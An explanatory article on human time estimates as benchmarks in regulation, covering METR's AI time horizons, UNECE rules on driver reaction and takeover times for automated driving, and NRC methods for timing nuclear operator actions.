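# Human time estimates as reference points for AI capability thresholds in regulation

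## What a human-time reference point is

A human-time reference point is the time a person takes to do something, used as a standard for judging an AI system's performance. It can range from about a second to several years. It may be a reaction time, such as how soon a competent driver brakes for an obstacle, or the time a task takes, such as how long a skilled programmer needs to repair a piece of software. Regulators, standards bodies and AI developers all use these reference points, partly because a legislator who has never run an AI test can understand an hour of skilled work much more easily than a score of 61% on a programming benchmark.

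### Speed and difficulty

Human time does two jobs in rules, and they have little in common beyond the clock.

One use of a human-time reference point is to require a machine to act at least as fast as a person. If a careful driver needs one second to notice a car cutting in and start braking, a rule can require an automated car to start braking within one second. Rules on automated driving do this with a driver model, a formula for how a competent and careful driver would react. Designers of nuclear plants and aircraft instead compare the time people need to act with the time left before harm follows, to decide whether they can leave a task to the crew.

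The other use of human time is to measure how difficult a task is. A task that takes a person eight hours counts as an eight-hour task even if the AI system finishes it in twenty minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups research tasks by hours of human work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks rated at two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks rated at four to eight. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, sorts its tasks by the time a skilled user would need, with "easy" below 30 minutes and "hard" above two hours.

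Overestimating the human time has opposite effects in the two uses. If a regulator records twice the true time, a speed requirement becomes too lenient, since the machine may take two seconds where a person would have taken one. A rule based on difficulty takes effect too early, since a system that can do five-hour work appears able to do ten-hour work. Erring toward a longer human time is therefore cautious when regulating AI laboratories, but not when regulating cars.

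### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known form of the difficulty measure, the 50% time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which a curve fitted to the system's results predicts success half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say the measure is attractive because its units are interpretable, though the units only work if human time can be converted into difficulty for AI.

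A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an AI system can run. METR, the non-profit evaluator where Kwa and colleagues did their work, makes this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and reports that when AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

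An AI also can't be relied on to do all work below its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or better. He also warned readers not to take the figures as exact. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

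The curve does not show how risk changes while an agent works, so a supervisor cannot use it to judge whether the third hour of a job is safer than the first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that the curve combines many different tasks, some of which suit the agent and some of which do not. Even if each task had its own constant risk of failure per minute, the average risk would appear to fall with time, because the high-risk tasks would drop out first.

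### Capability thresholds and other kinds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a law or a company policy requires some action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. A threshold with a human-time reference point defines that level by how long work takes a person, for example the ability to finish work that takes a skilled person a month. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes a threshold that Anthropic will cross when help from its own models doubles the pace of its research, so that two years of progress takes one. Before then, Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and to monitor all its internal AI work closely. This threshold doesn't use a human-time reference point, because it measures the pace of research rather than the time a person needs for a task.

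Other thresholds use quantities that are easier to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses limits on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it. But it is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests to help determine which safeguards a model needs.

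A revenue threshold picks out companies that can afford to comply, whatever their models can do. A harm threshold, measured in deaths or money, is closest to what the public cares about, but a regulator must either wait for the damage or forecast it. Heim and Koessler judge risk estimates much harder to obtain than compute figures. Capability sits between compute and harm but has no natural unit, so human time can serve as one.

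### Where the number comes from

Human times can be measured by timing people, estimated by people, or estimated by a language model. A timed baseline is the measured time people take to do a task, and someone paid to attempt a task for this purpose is a baseliner. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, which covered 148 of their 169 tasks. For the other 21, they used untimed estimates, which are judgments of how long a task would take a person, made without timing anyone on it. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, uses human times estimated by a language model.

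The remaining method is to calculate a structural estimate from the parts of a task, for example by multiplying the number of steps in a procedure by a time per step, or by adding up the times for subtasks. This method can easily produce very long times. A thousand one-hour maths problems add up to a thousand hours of labour, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

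Timed baselines are the best evidence of the three, but they are scarce for long tasks, where the stakes are higher, because paying several professionals to spend a month each on the same task is expensive. METR's Kwa reported a colleague's observation that most of the longer tasks in the suite had no baselines, and by May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their lengths are estimates.

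### What a rule has to specify

A human time estimate such as "eight hours" is definite only if it specifies whose time is being measured. METR's baseliners are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and Kwa expects that top engineers would be faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the LessWrong forum, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The effect on the measured speed of progress was far smaller, as the doubling time (the calendar time in which the horizon of the best AI systems doubles) moved by less than 10% in every variation.

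Context can matter more than skill in how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know that neither the task description nor an outside expert would supply, such as which part of a program broke last time. They gave contractors real repair jobs from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. Over the four jobs with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR advises people to read its hours as those of a low-context worker, someone skilled but new to the project. Four comparisons are very few, but if the ratio held more widely, a task that METR rates at eight hours would take the code's maintainer between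 half an hour and an hour and a half.

Human time also depends on which tools the person may use. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts on most of their longer tasks if baseliners used forbidden AI tools, but baseliners could use AI on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The reference person in *WeirdML Time Horizons* is a median AI researcher with no AI help. AI help shortens the human time, which makes the same AI system look less capable. If a rule doesn't specify which tools are allowed, its reference times will fall as the tools improve.

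Success has to be defined for the people as well as the AI. On their longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded, and they used only the successful ones to set task lengths. They excluded the failures because some people lacked the expertise and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. Still, a person quitting after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours and uses the average score of people who worked for about that long as the pass mark.

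Finally, people differ in speed, so even a careful measurement gives a spread of times. A rule must specify whether it refers to the mean, the median or a point in the slow tail.

### Skewed times and the geometric mean

The choice matters because times rarely follow a symmetrical bell curve. The basic reason, according to Rummel (2017), is that time cannot be negative. A task that takes most people two hours may take someone else eight, but nobody can beat the two hours by more than two. The times therefore bunch up at the short end and trail off to the right. Kwa and colleagues found that their baseline times were roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. In such data, someone who takes twice the typical time is about as common as someone who takes half of it.

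If three people need 1, 2 and 8 hours for the same task, the arithmetic mean is (1 + 2 + 8) / 3, or about 3.7 hours, which is longer than two of the three people needed. The median, the middle value, is 2 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back gives the same result. If the slowest person had taken 16 hours, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 6.3 hours and the geometric mean to 3.2. The median would have stayed at 2 because the middle value would not have changed.

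That last property wastes information when there are few people. Sauro and Lewis (2010), in *Average Task Times in Usability Tests*, ran simulations on data from 61 software tasks that many people had attempted, to find the best way to summarise how long people take. They found that the geometric mean estimated the centre of the whole population with, on average, 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean partly because it predicted the success of AI systems better than the arithmetic mean did.

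The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows with the skew. MeasuringU's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* gives an example of six times between 45 and 135 seconds, with a geometric mean of 68 seconds and an arithmetic mean of about 73. For a log-normal distribution, the arithmetic mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the times. If times typically differ from the median by a factor of two, σ is about 0.69 and the arithmetic mean is 27% above the median. METR's Kwa estimated a similar gap in METR's own data, where switching to arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%.

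The geometric mean is not right for every rule. An employer who has to pay all three people in the example pays for 11 hours, so the arithmetic mean of 3.7 hours is the right figure for a budget. A safety engineer who must allow for slow people needs the tail of the distribution. A log-normal curve fitted to 1, 2 and 8 hours implies that one person in twenty would need more than about 14 hours. Three people are too few to give a reliable estimate of the tail, but a rule that has to protect against the slowest operator still cannot be based on the middle of the distribution.

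## The reaction time of a careful driver as the bar for automated driving

Automated driving offers the clearest case of a human time in a binding rule for a machine. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions a carmaker must meet to get approval for an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches without help from the driver. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

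The regulation forbids the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it, and Annex 3 contains two models of what such a driver could do. The regulation does not make it fully clear how binding these models are. The main text makes them optional guidance for situations it does not regulate directly, but the annex uses "can", "should" and "shall" in different places.

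### A driver with a fixed delay

The annex covers three emergencies: a car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and the car ahead brakes hard. Its "Performance model 1" describes a driver who can only respond by braking and always takes the same time to start.

In a cut-in, this simulated driver ignores the neighbouring car's ordinary wandering, which the annex puts at up to 0.375 metres either side of the middle of the lane. Once the car's centre drifts further than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking therefore begins 1.15 seconds after the drift passes the limit, provided the cars are by then less than 2 seconds from a collision at their current speeds. The deceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared (m/s²). When the car ahead brakes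 hard, the 0.4 seconds start as its deceleration passes 5 m/s². The 1.15-second figure is a structural estimate because it is the sum of the stages of a response.

A tester can put this driver into a simulated scenario with given speeds and distances. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision is classed as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the collision is classed as unpreventable, and the system only has to limit the damage. The model sets a minimum, because the drafters expected automated systems to avoid some collisions that a human driver could not.

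### What half a second changes

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h past a queue for an exit, and a car in the queue, moving at 20 km/h, pulls out in front of it. The automated car is closing the gap at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The gap is 27 metres when the slower car drifts past the 0.375-metre limit.

In the 1.15 seconds before braking begins, the automated car covers 19.2 metres and the gap shrinks by 12.8 metres, to 14.2. As the simulated driver brakes to the speed of the slow car, the gap shrinks by another 6.2 metres while the deceleration builds up and 5.1 metres at full deceleration. The total is 24.1 metres, so the driver avoids the collision with about 3 metres to spare. The scenario is preventable, so an automated car that hits the slow car has failed.

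If the simulated driver takes half a second longer to react, the gap shrinks by 18.3 metres before braking begins, leaving 8.7 metres when the driver needs 11.3. The cars collide while the automated car is still going about 23 km/h faster than the slow one. The same cut-in now counts as unpreventable, so the automated car may hit the slow car without breaching the standard. If the driver reacts half a second sooner than in the annex, a gap of 18.6 metres is enough to avoid a collision.

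A short formula gives the required gap to within about ten centimetres in this example:

gap ≈ v × (T + b/2) + v² / (2a)

Here v is the closing speed, T the delay before braking, b the time that the deceleration takes to build up, and a the full deceleration. Every extra half second of delay increases the gap needed by the distance the cars close in that time, which is 5.6 metres in the example and 9.7 metres at a closing speed of 70 km/h.

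For a simple cut-in, where the other car holds its speed, the main text has a separate binding formula. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the initial closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² to the other car's speed, divided by v. That leaves 0.35 seconds for everything else. Timing starts later than in the annex, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the requirement applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

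In the example, the binding formula gives 1.28 seconds, or a gap of 14.2 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide that moves sideways at one metre per second in a 3.5-metre lane takes about 0.8 seconds to get from the annex's starting point to the formula's. A simulated driver who only just avoids the collision would have 15.5 metres left when the car reaches the formula's starting point, so the binding formula is slightly stricter here than the annex's human driver.

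### Drivers who anticipate

A driver modelled with a fixed reaction delay does nothing until there is an emergency and then brakes as hard as possible. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre object in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that real drivers often avoid the emergency. A defensive driver who sees a neighbouring car edging sideways eases off early and may never need to brake hard.

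Mattas and colleagues compared four driver models. Two were already in the regulation, and a third, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, came from industry. In all three, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The fourth, the researchers' own Fuzzy Safety Model, lets the driver brake gently in anticipation. They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that count as unpreventable, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model classified scenarios from real traffic best. However, the researchers were judging their own model, and they tested it on everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. Because of the comparison, the model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation, where it became "Performance model 2".

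The simulated driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model first checks whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to end up in the way. If so, the driver compares the gap with the distance needed for a comfortable stop and the shorter distance needed to stop with maximum braking. "Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a danger can be partly present. The further the gap falls below the comfortable distance, the harder the driver brakes, up to 4 m/s², or up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

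| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock in a cut-in | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The other car is on course to get in the way, and the gap is below the comfortable distance |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Maximum deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

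The two models have the same 0.75-second delay, but their drivers can brake at very different times. Suppose the slow car in the example starts from the middle of its lane and moves sideways at one metre per second. The fixed-delay driver's clock starts almost 0.4 seconds after the first sideways movement, and the driver brakes about 1.5 seconds after that movement, with 14 metres left. In the Fuzzy Safety Model, the clock starts with the first movement, so the driver brakes after 0.75 seconds, with 23 metres left, and needs to decelerate at only about 4 m/s². The 0.75 seconds would therefore mean little in another rule that didn't specify what starts the clock.

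Industry resisted the new model. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, a register of the negotiating documents, lists several joint papers from CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers. In April 2021 they filed observations on the Commission's approach, and in July they filed a paper of "concerns" about the proposed performance model and another on feasible decelerations. The Commission and its research centre (JRC) had meanwhile replied in *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021) to OICA's comments on testing additional scenarios and sorting scenarios by how critical they are. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs from later that year describes the new model as "introduced for reference". The Commission got its model into the annex, but the fixed-delay model remained, and the annex does not rank the two.

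### The models against real near-crashes

Neither model had been tested on real emergencies when it entered the regulation. The fixed-delay model developed from a February 2020 Japanese proposal for an "attentive human driver". According to slides by Ciuffo, it drew on a large database of natural driving and on general considerations about driver behavior. The regulation gives no reasons for the values.

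In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) ran the missing test by putting simulated drivers into recorded near-crashes. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study that filmed more than 3,000 American volunteers driving their usual routes over two years. They took 209 of 685 dangerous cut-ins for review. An earlier project and their own checks reduced these to 38 near-crashes by excluding distracted drivers, drivers who steered instead of braking, and unclear video. They reconstructed both cars' movements from the footage, then removed the real driver's braking so that the car continued at constant speed, and simulated when each model driver would brake.

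The simulated driver, which has a fixed reaction delay, reacted in 34 of the 38 events. In 27 of those, it braked later than the real driver, typically by half a second. Without any braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash. The simulated "competent and careful" driver crashed in three, so it failed to prevent one in eight of these crashes. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways unusually fast. Real drivers seem to respond sooner when a car swerves than when it drifts, but the model uses the same delay for both.

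The driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed but erred in the opposite direction, braking earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one of these the other car was still two lanes away. The two simulated drivers were thus roughly 1.2 seconds apart on much the same events, although their stated reaction times differ by only 0.4 seconds. Most of the difference is because the two models start counting the reaction time from different triggers.

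Selection cannot explain much of the gap between the human and simulated drivers. The sample includes only people who avoided a crash, which puts any simulated driver that crashes at a disadvantage, but only three of the original 685 cut-ins ended in a crash, against three of 38 for the fixed-delay driver. The age of the drivers matters more. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. If so, a good model of a careful driver should brake somewhat earlier than these people did, which makes the fixed-delay model look worse and the Fuzzy Safety Model a little better. The study covers only cut-ins, and 38 events are too few to determine the right delay.

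A half-second change in reaction time also reversed the verdict in the example. If real drivers brake as hard as the simulated one but half a second sooner, they avoid the slow car from any gap above 18.6 metres. Under the fixed-delay model, the collision counts as unpreventable at any gap below 24.1 metres. If the car cuts in at a gap between those distances, an automated vehicle would therefore be excused for a collision that ordinary drivers would avoid.

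A model that brakes too early sets the bar too high. Olleja and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car that drifts slightly, as cars do, and a second or two later swerves into the simulated driver's lane. The driver in the Fuzzy Safety Model has already slowed down because of the drift and avoids the collision. No careful person would have reacted to the drift, so the model classifies the collision as preventable even though people could not have prevented it. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed, and checking when the simulated driver brakes as well as whether a crash follows.

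### The time to take back control

UNECE's lane-keeping regulation also specifies how long the system must give the driver to take over. When the system cannot continue, it must signal a request to take over with a light and either a sound or a vibration. It must escalate the request after 4 seconds at the latest. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system may start stopping the car, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It is meant to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s².

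At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the request has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

The 10 seconds apply to a driver who is belted in and awake. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of readiness in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver at once, and after 15 seconds of warning it must ask the driver to take over. It must also ask if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second. In a severe failure the system may begin stopping the car immediately, so the driver may not get the full 10 seconds.

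Overestimating the human time is cautious when setting the takeover time, because a longer allowance gives a slow driver more chance to respond. Designers of nuclear plants and aircraft allow similar margins for their crews. The takeover time does not replace the reaction time in the driver models, because the system keeps driving during the 10 seconds and must still avoid any car that cuts in.

### The global rules of 2026

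On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general, UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Under one, authorities approve a type of vehicle and other countries recognise the approval. The other, which the United States has joined, leaves more to each country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of a new global regulation into its own rules. A member that finds it cannot do so must tell the forum why.

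The draft global regulation on automated driving systems keeps the "competent and careful human driver" as a benchmark. Its central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as such a driver. The lane-keeping regulation uses the benchmark to sort individual scenarios into preventable and unpreventable, whereas the new rules use it to set an overall level of safety that the manufacturer must show the system reaches. The manufacturer does this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety cases,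 safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

No reaction time in seconds appears to remain in the standard. UNECE's summaries of the two regulations mention none, and the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the draft with rules that prescribe a single bright-line metric. American carmakers, through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), complained about this gap to the US regulator in February, saying that the comparison with a careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". The Alliance argued that the draft did not define the human baseline or specify how a manufacturer would prove that its system matched it. Under American law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so safety standards must be objective enough for them to tell whether they comply. The Alliance supported adopting the global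 regulation but asked for measurable criteria for particular scenarios.

The drafters left the method to manufacturers. On 31 May 2026 Britain proposed wording to explain the careful driver standard in UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), and a version of it appears in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, judge the system's behaviour directly, or combine approaches, with no presumption that one is better. If they use data on real drivers, they must select and interpret it appropriately.

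This does not answer the Alliance's objection, since two manufacturers could satisfy the guidance with careful drivers whose reaction times differ by half a second. But the lane-keeping regulation did have an objective number, and judging by the near-crashes, its fixed-delay driver was too slow. A precise number in the guidance would have made compliance easy to check, but if it were wrong, it would have excused avoidable collisions in every country that applied it. Without one, the approval authority has to notice when a manufacturer has chosen a conveniently slow driver.

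The guidance is not final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent it to the forum in September 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. The guidance introduces no new obligations, so even a reaction time in one of its examples would not bind anyone.

A manufacturer may still use a driver model in its safety case by choosing one as its reference driver. Driver models are also being used in other ways. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a test campaign that used the Fuzzy Safety Model to grade preventable cut-ins by difficulty, so that a limited number of tests could cover a wide range.

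Takeover time is also unsettled. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require the system to abandon the handover and bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user is not properly engaged when "the time available for transition has expired". The summary does not specify that time in seconds. The adopted text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, so another proposal would establish that an early notice to get ready does not start it.

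## The time allowed to operators in nuclear plants and aircraft

The ten seconds that a driver gets to take back control are a small example of a calculation that nuclear regulators have worked on since the 1970s. They compare the time available, from the first sign of trouble until harm follows if nobody acts, with the time required for operators to understand that sign and carry out the right action. If the time required is comfortably shorter than the time available, a designer may leave the task to people. Otherwise the designer has to automate the task or change the plant so that nobody needs to do it.

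In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the choice between operators and automatic controls as an open safety issue. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff made the rough assumption in 1982 that a trained operator would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, while an automatic control would fail about once in 10,000. The staff estimated that automating more actions would cost $72 million across 143 plants, but thought their comparison of costs and benefits could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements because it judged that plant simulators, better training and better procedures had dealt with the concern.

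Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a simpler approach. In *Early initiation of safety systems*, its guidance for inspectors, ONR expects safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator. A fixed time is easy to check but takes little account of how simple an action is. A regulator that accepts a separate case for each plant needs a way to establish how long people actually take.

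### A person in place of a fire barrier

The NRC worked out such a method for fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. Rules issued in 1980 therefore require plants to separate the two, for example with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants relied instead on staff who would leave the control room during a fire and operate valves or circuit breakers by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), finalized in October 2007, sets out how its staff should judge requests to do this.

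In the document, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

Timing starts when an alarm goes off or a worker notices the fire. The control room crew diagnoses the problem by confirming the fire and finding out where it is. The crew decides what to do, using the procedure for that part of the plant, and assigns someone to do it. That person collects any tools, keys and protective equipment, travels to the right place and acts. Finally, the crew confirms that the action worked. The plant totals these times, adds a margin, and compares the result with the time available.

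In a hypothetical example from the document, a fire could open relief valves and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An operator can prevent this by pulling the right fuses from an electrical cabinet.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire, and find the procedure | 5 |
| Assign an operator and give instructions | 1 |
| Travel to the cabinet | 1 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 |
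| Report back to the control room | 1 |
| **Demonstrated time** | **9** |
| Margin of 100% | 9 |
| **Time required, with margin** | **18** |
| **Time available** | **20** |

The action passes with two minutes to spare. If the operator had needed two and a half minutes to reach the cabinet instead of one, the demonstrated time would have been 10.5 minutes and the doubled time 21, so the action would have failed. Pulling the fuses takes only one of the nine minutes, while finding out that there is a fire and where it is takes more than half.

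An error in the 20 minutes matters as much as an error in the nine. Engineers calculate the time available from how the reactor and its cooling systems would respond, and they have to assume the fire does its damage at the worst moment, which is usually but not always the earliest possible one. A backup diesel generator that is already running may fail within three minutes of losing its cooling water, but if the water is lost before the generator starts, operators can keep it switched off for later use.

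A plant that fails the comparison can put equipment closer to where people will need it, share the work among more staff, or build the fire barrier after all. It can also recalculate the time available with less pessimistic assumptions. That is reasonable if the original assumptions were too pessimistic, but it lets the plant pass without operators acting any faster. A 1997 NRC notice describes a plant whose emergency water intake delivered less water than it was designed to. The company planned to have operators shut off nonessential cooling loads and changed an assumption in the plant's design basis to give them enough time.

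### What the demonstration has to include

The nine minutes in the example represent a timed baseline, and the NRC sets detailed conditions for measuring one. At least one established crew, chosen at random, must carry out the action with the minimum number of staff. The plant may not choose from only the most recently trained crews or gather the tools beforehand. If the plant's valve handwheels tend to be stiff, the crew should turn stiff ones. People should start where they would normally be working, which may be a long way from the control room, and should wear breathing apparatus if a real fire might require it.

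The plant generally cannot count on a manual action if smoke could seriously reduce visibility, and the same person cannot be responsible for both the action and fighting the fire. If the fire might damage equipment before the crew can protect it, the plant also has to time the repair. In another of the document's examples, an operator sent to pull some circuit breakers finds that three valves have already closed by themselves, so the step takes fifteen minutes instead of three.

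An evaluation under these criteria takes a lot of work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, which covers one plant, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to handle. The NRC insists on demonstrations because untimed estimates tend to be too short. In an extreme case, staff expected a complex set of actions to take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

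### Why the margin was a factor of two

Even a good demonstration omits some factors that could make a real response slower. Plants will not expose staff to toxic smoke to time them, and a crew that knows it is in a drill does not feel the same pressure. Other crews may also be slower than the one tested. The NRC looked for data on how much time these factors add and found none it could use directly, so in April and May 2004 it asked six experts, including specialists in fire risk and human factors, plant inspectors and a former reactor operator.

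The experts first considered the fuse example. Each privately estimated how much time a real fire might add to the nine minutes, and the answers ranged from 1 minute to 30. After they explained their reasoning to each other, five of the six settled on 9 to 12 extra minutes, which roughly doubled the demonstrated time. The sixth settled on 18, which tripled it to 27 minutes, and by that estimate the action would have failed.

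The experts then considered a crew that waits until the valves open before pulling the fuses. All six estimates were more than double the demonstrated time, and one was 6.6 times as long. However, the experts were short of time and did not revise these estimates. A longer sequence involving two operators took 24 minutes in the demonstration, and the experts' totals for it ranged from 28 to 46 minutes.

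The panel eventually decided that plants should account for variation in the fire when calculating the time available, and should include breathing apparatus and long walks in the demonstration. For the remaining difficulties, including the time needed to notice and correct a mistake, the panel recommended a margin of at least 100% of the demonstrated time.

This is weak evidence for a precise factor. The estimates for the fuses may have converged because the experts learned from each other or because they deferred to each other, and the NRC warns that a dominant member can sway such a panel. A factor of two also leaves only a modest margin for slow crews. If crew times are log-normal and the demonstration uses a crew of median speed, doubling the demonstrated time covers about 95% of crews when they typically differ from the median by a factor of 1.5, but only about 84% when they typically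 differ by a factor of two. Neither figure allows for smoke or faulty radios.

The NRC never made the factor binding. It convened the panel to support a new rule but later abandoned the rule, and NUREG-1852 describes the panel's work only as an illustration. A plant may justify a different margin or show that its estimate of the time required is already cautious enough.

### A fixed delay and a minute for each manipulation

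Plant designers need to estimate operators' response times before there is a plant in which to run a demonstration. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), usually called ANSI/ANS-58.8, provided a formula for a structural estimate. It adds together a fixed time for diagnosis, a fixed time for starting to act, and one minute for each separate manipulation, such as turning a switch.

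*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures, where n is the number of manipulations. The fixed times depend on how often engineers expect an event to happen at a given reactor.

| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 | 11 |
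| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 | 18 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 | 30 |

The formula allows almost four times as long for turning a switch in a rare accident as in a common one, though the action itself takes no longer. Nearly all the time is for working out what has happened, so a designer who puts the event in the wrong row changes the total far more than one who miscounts the manipulations by one or two.

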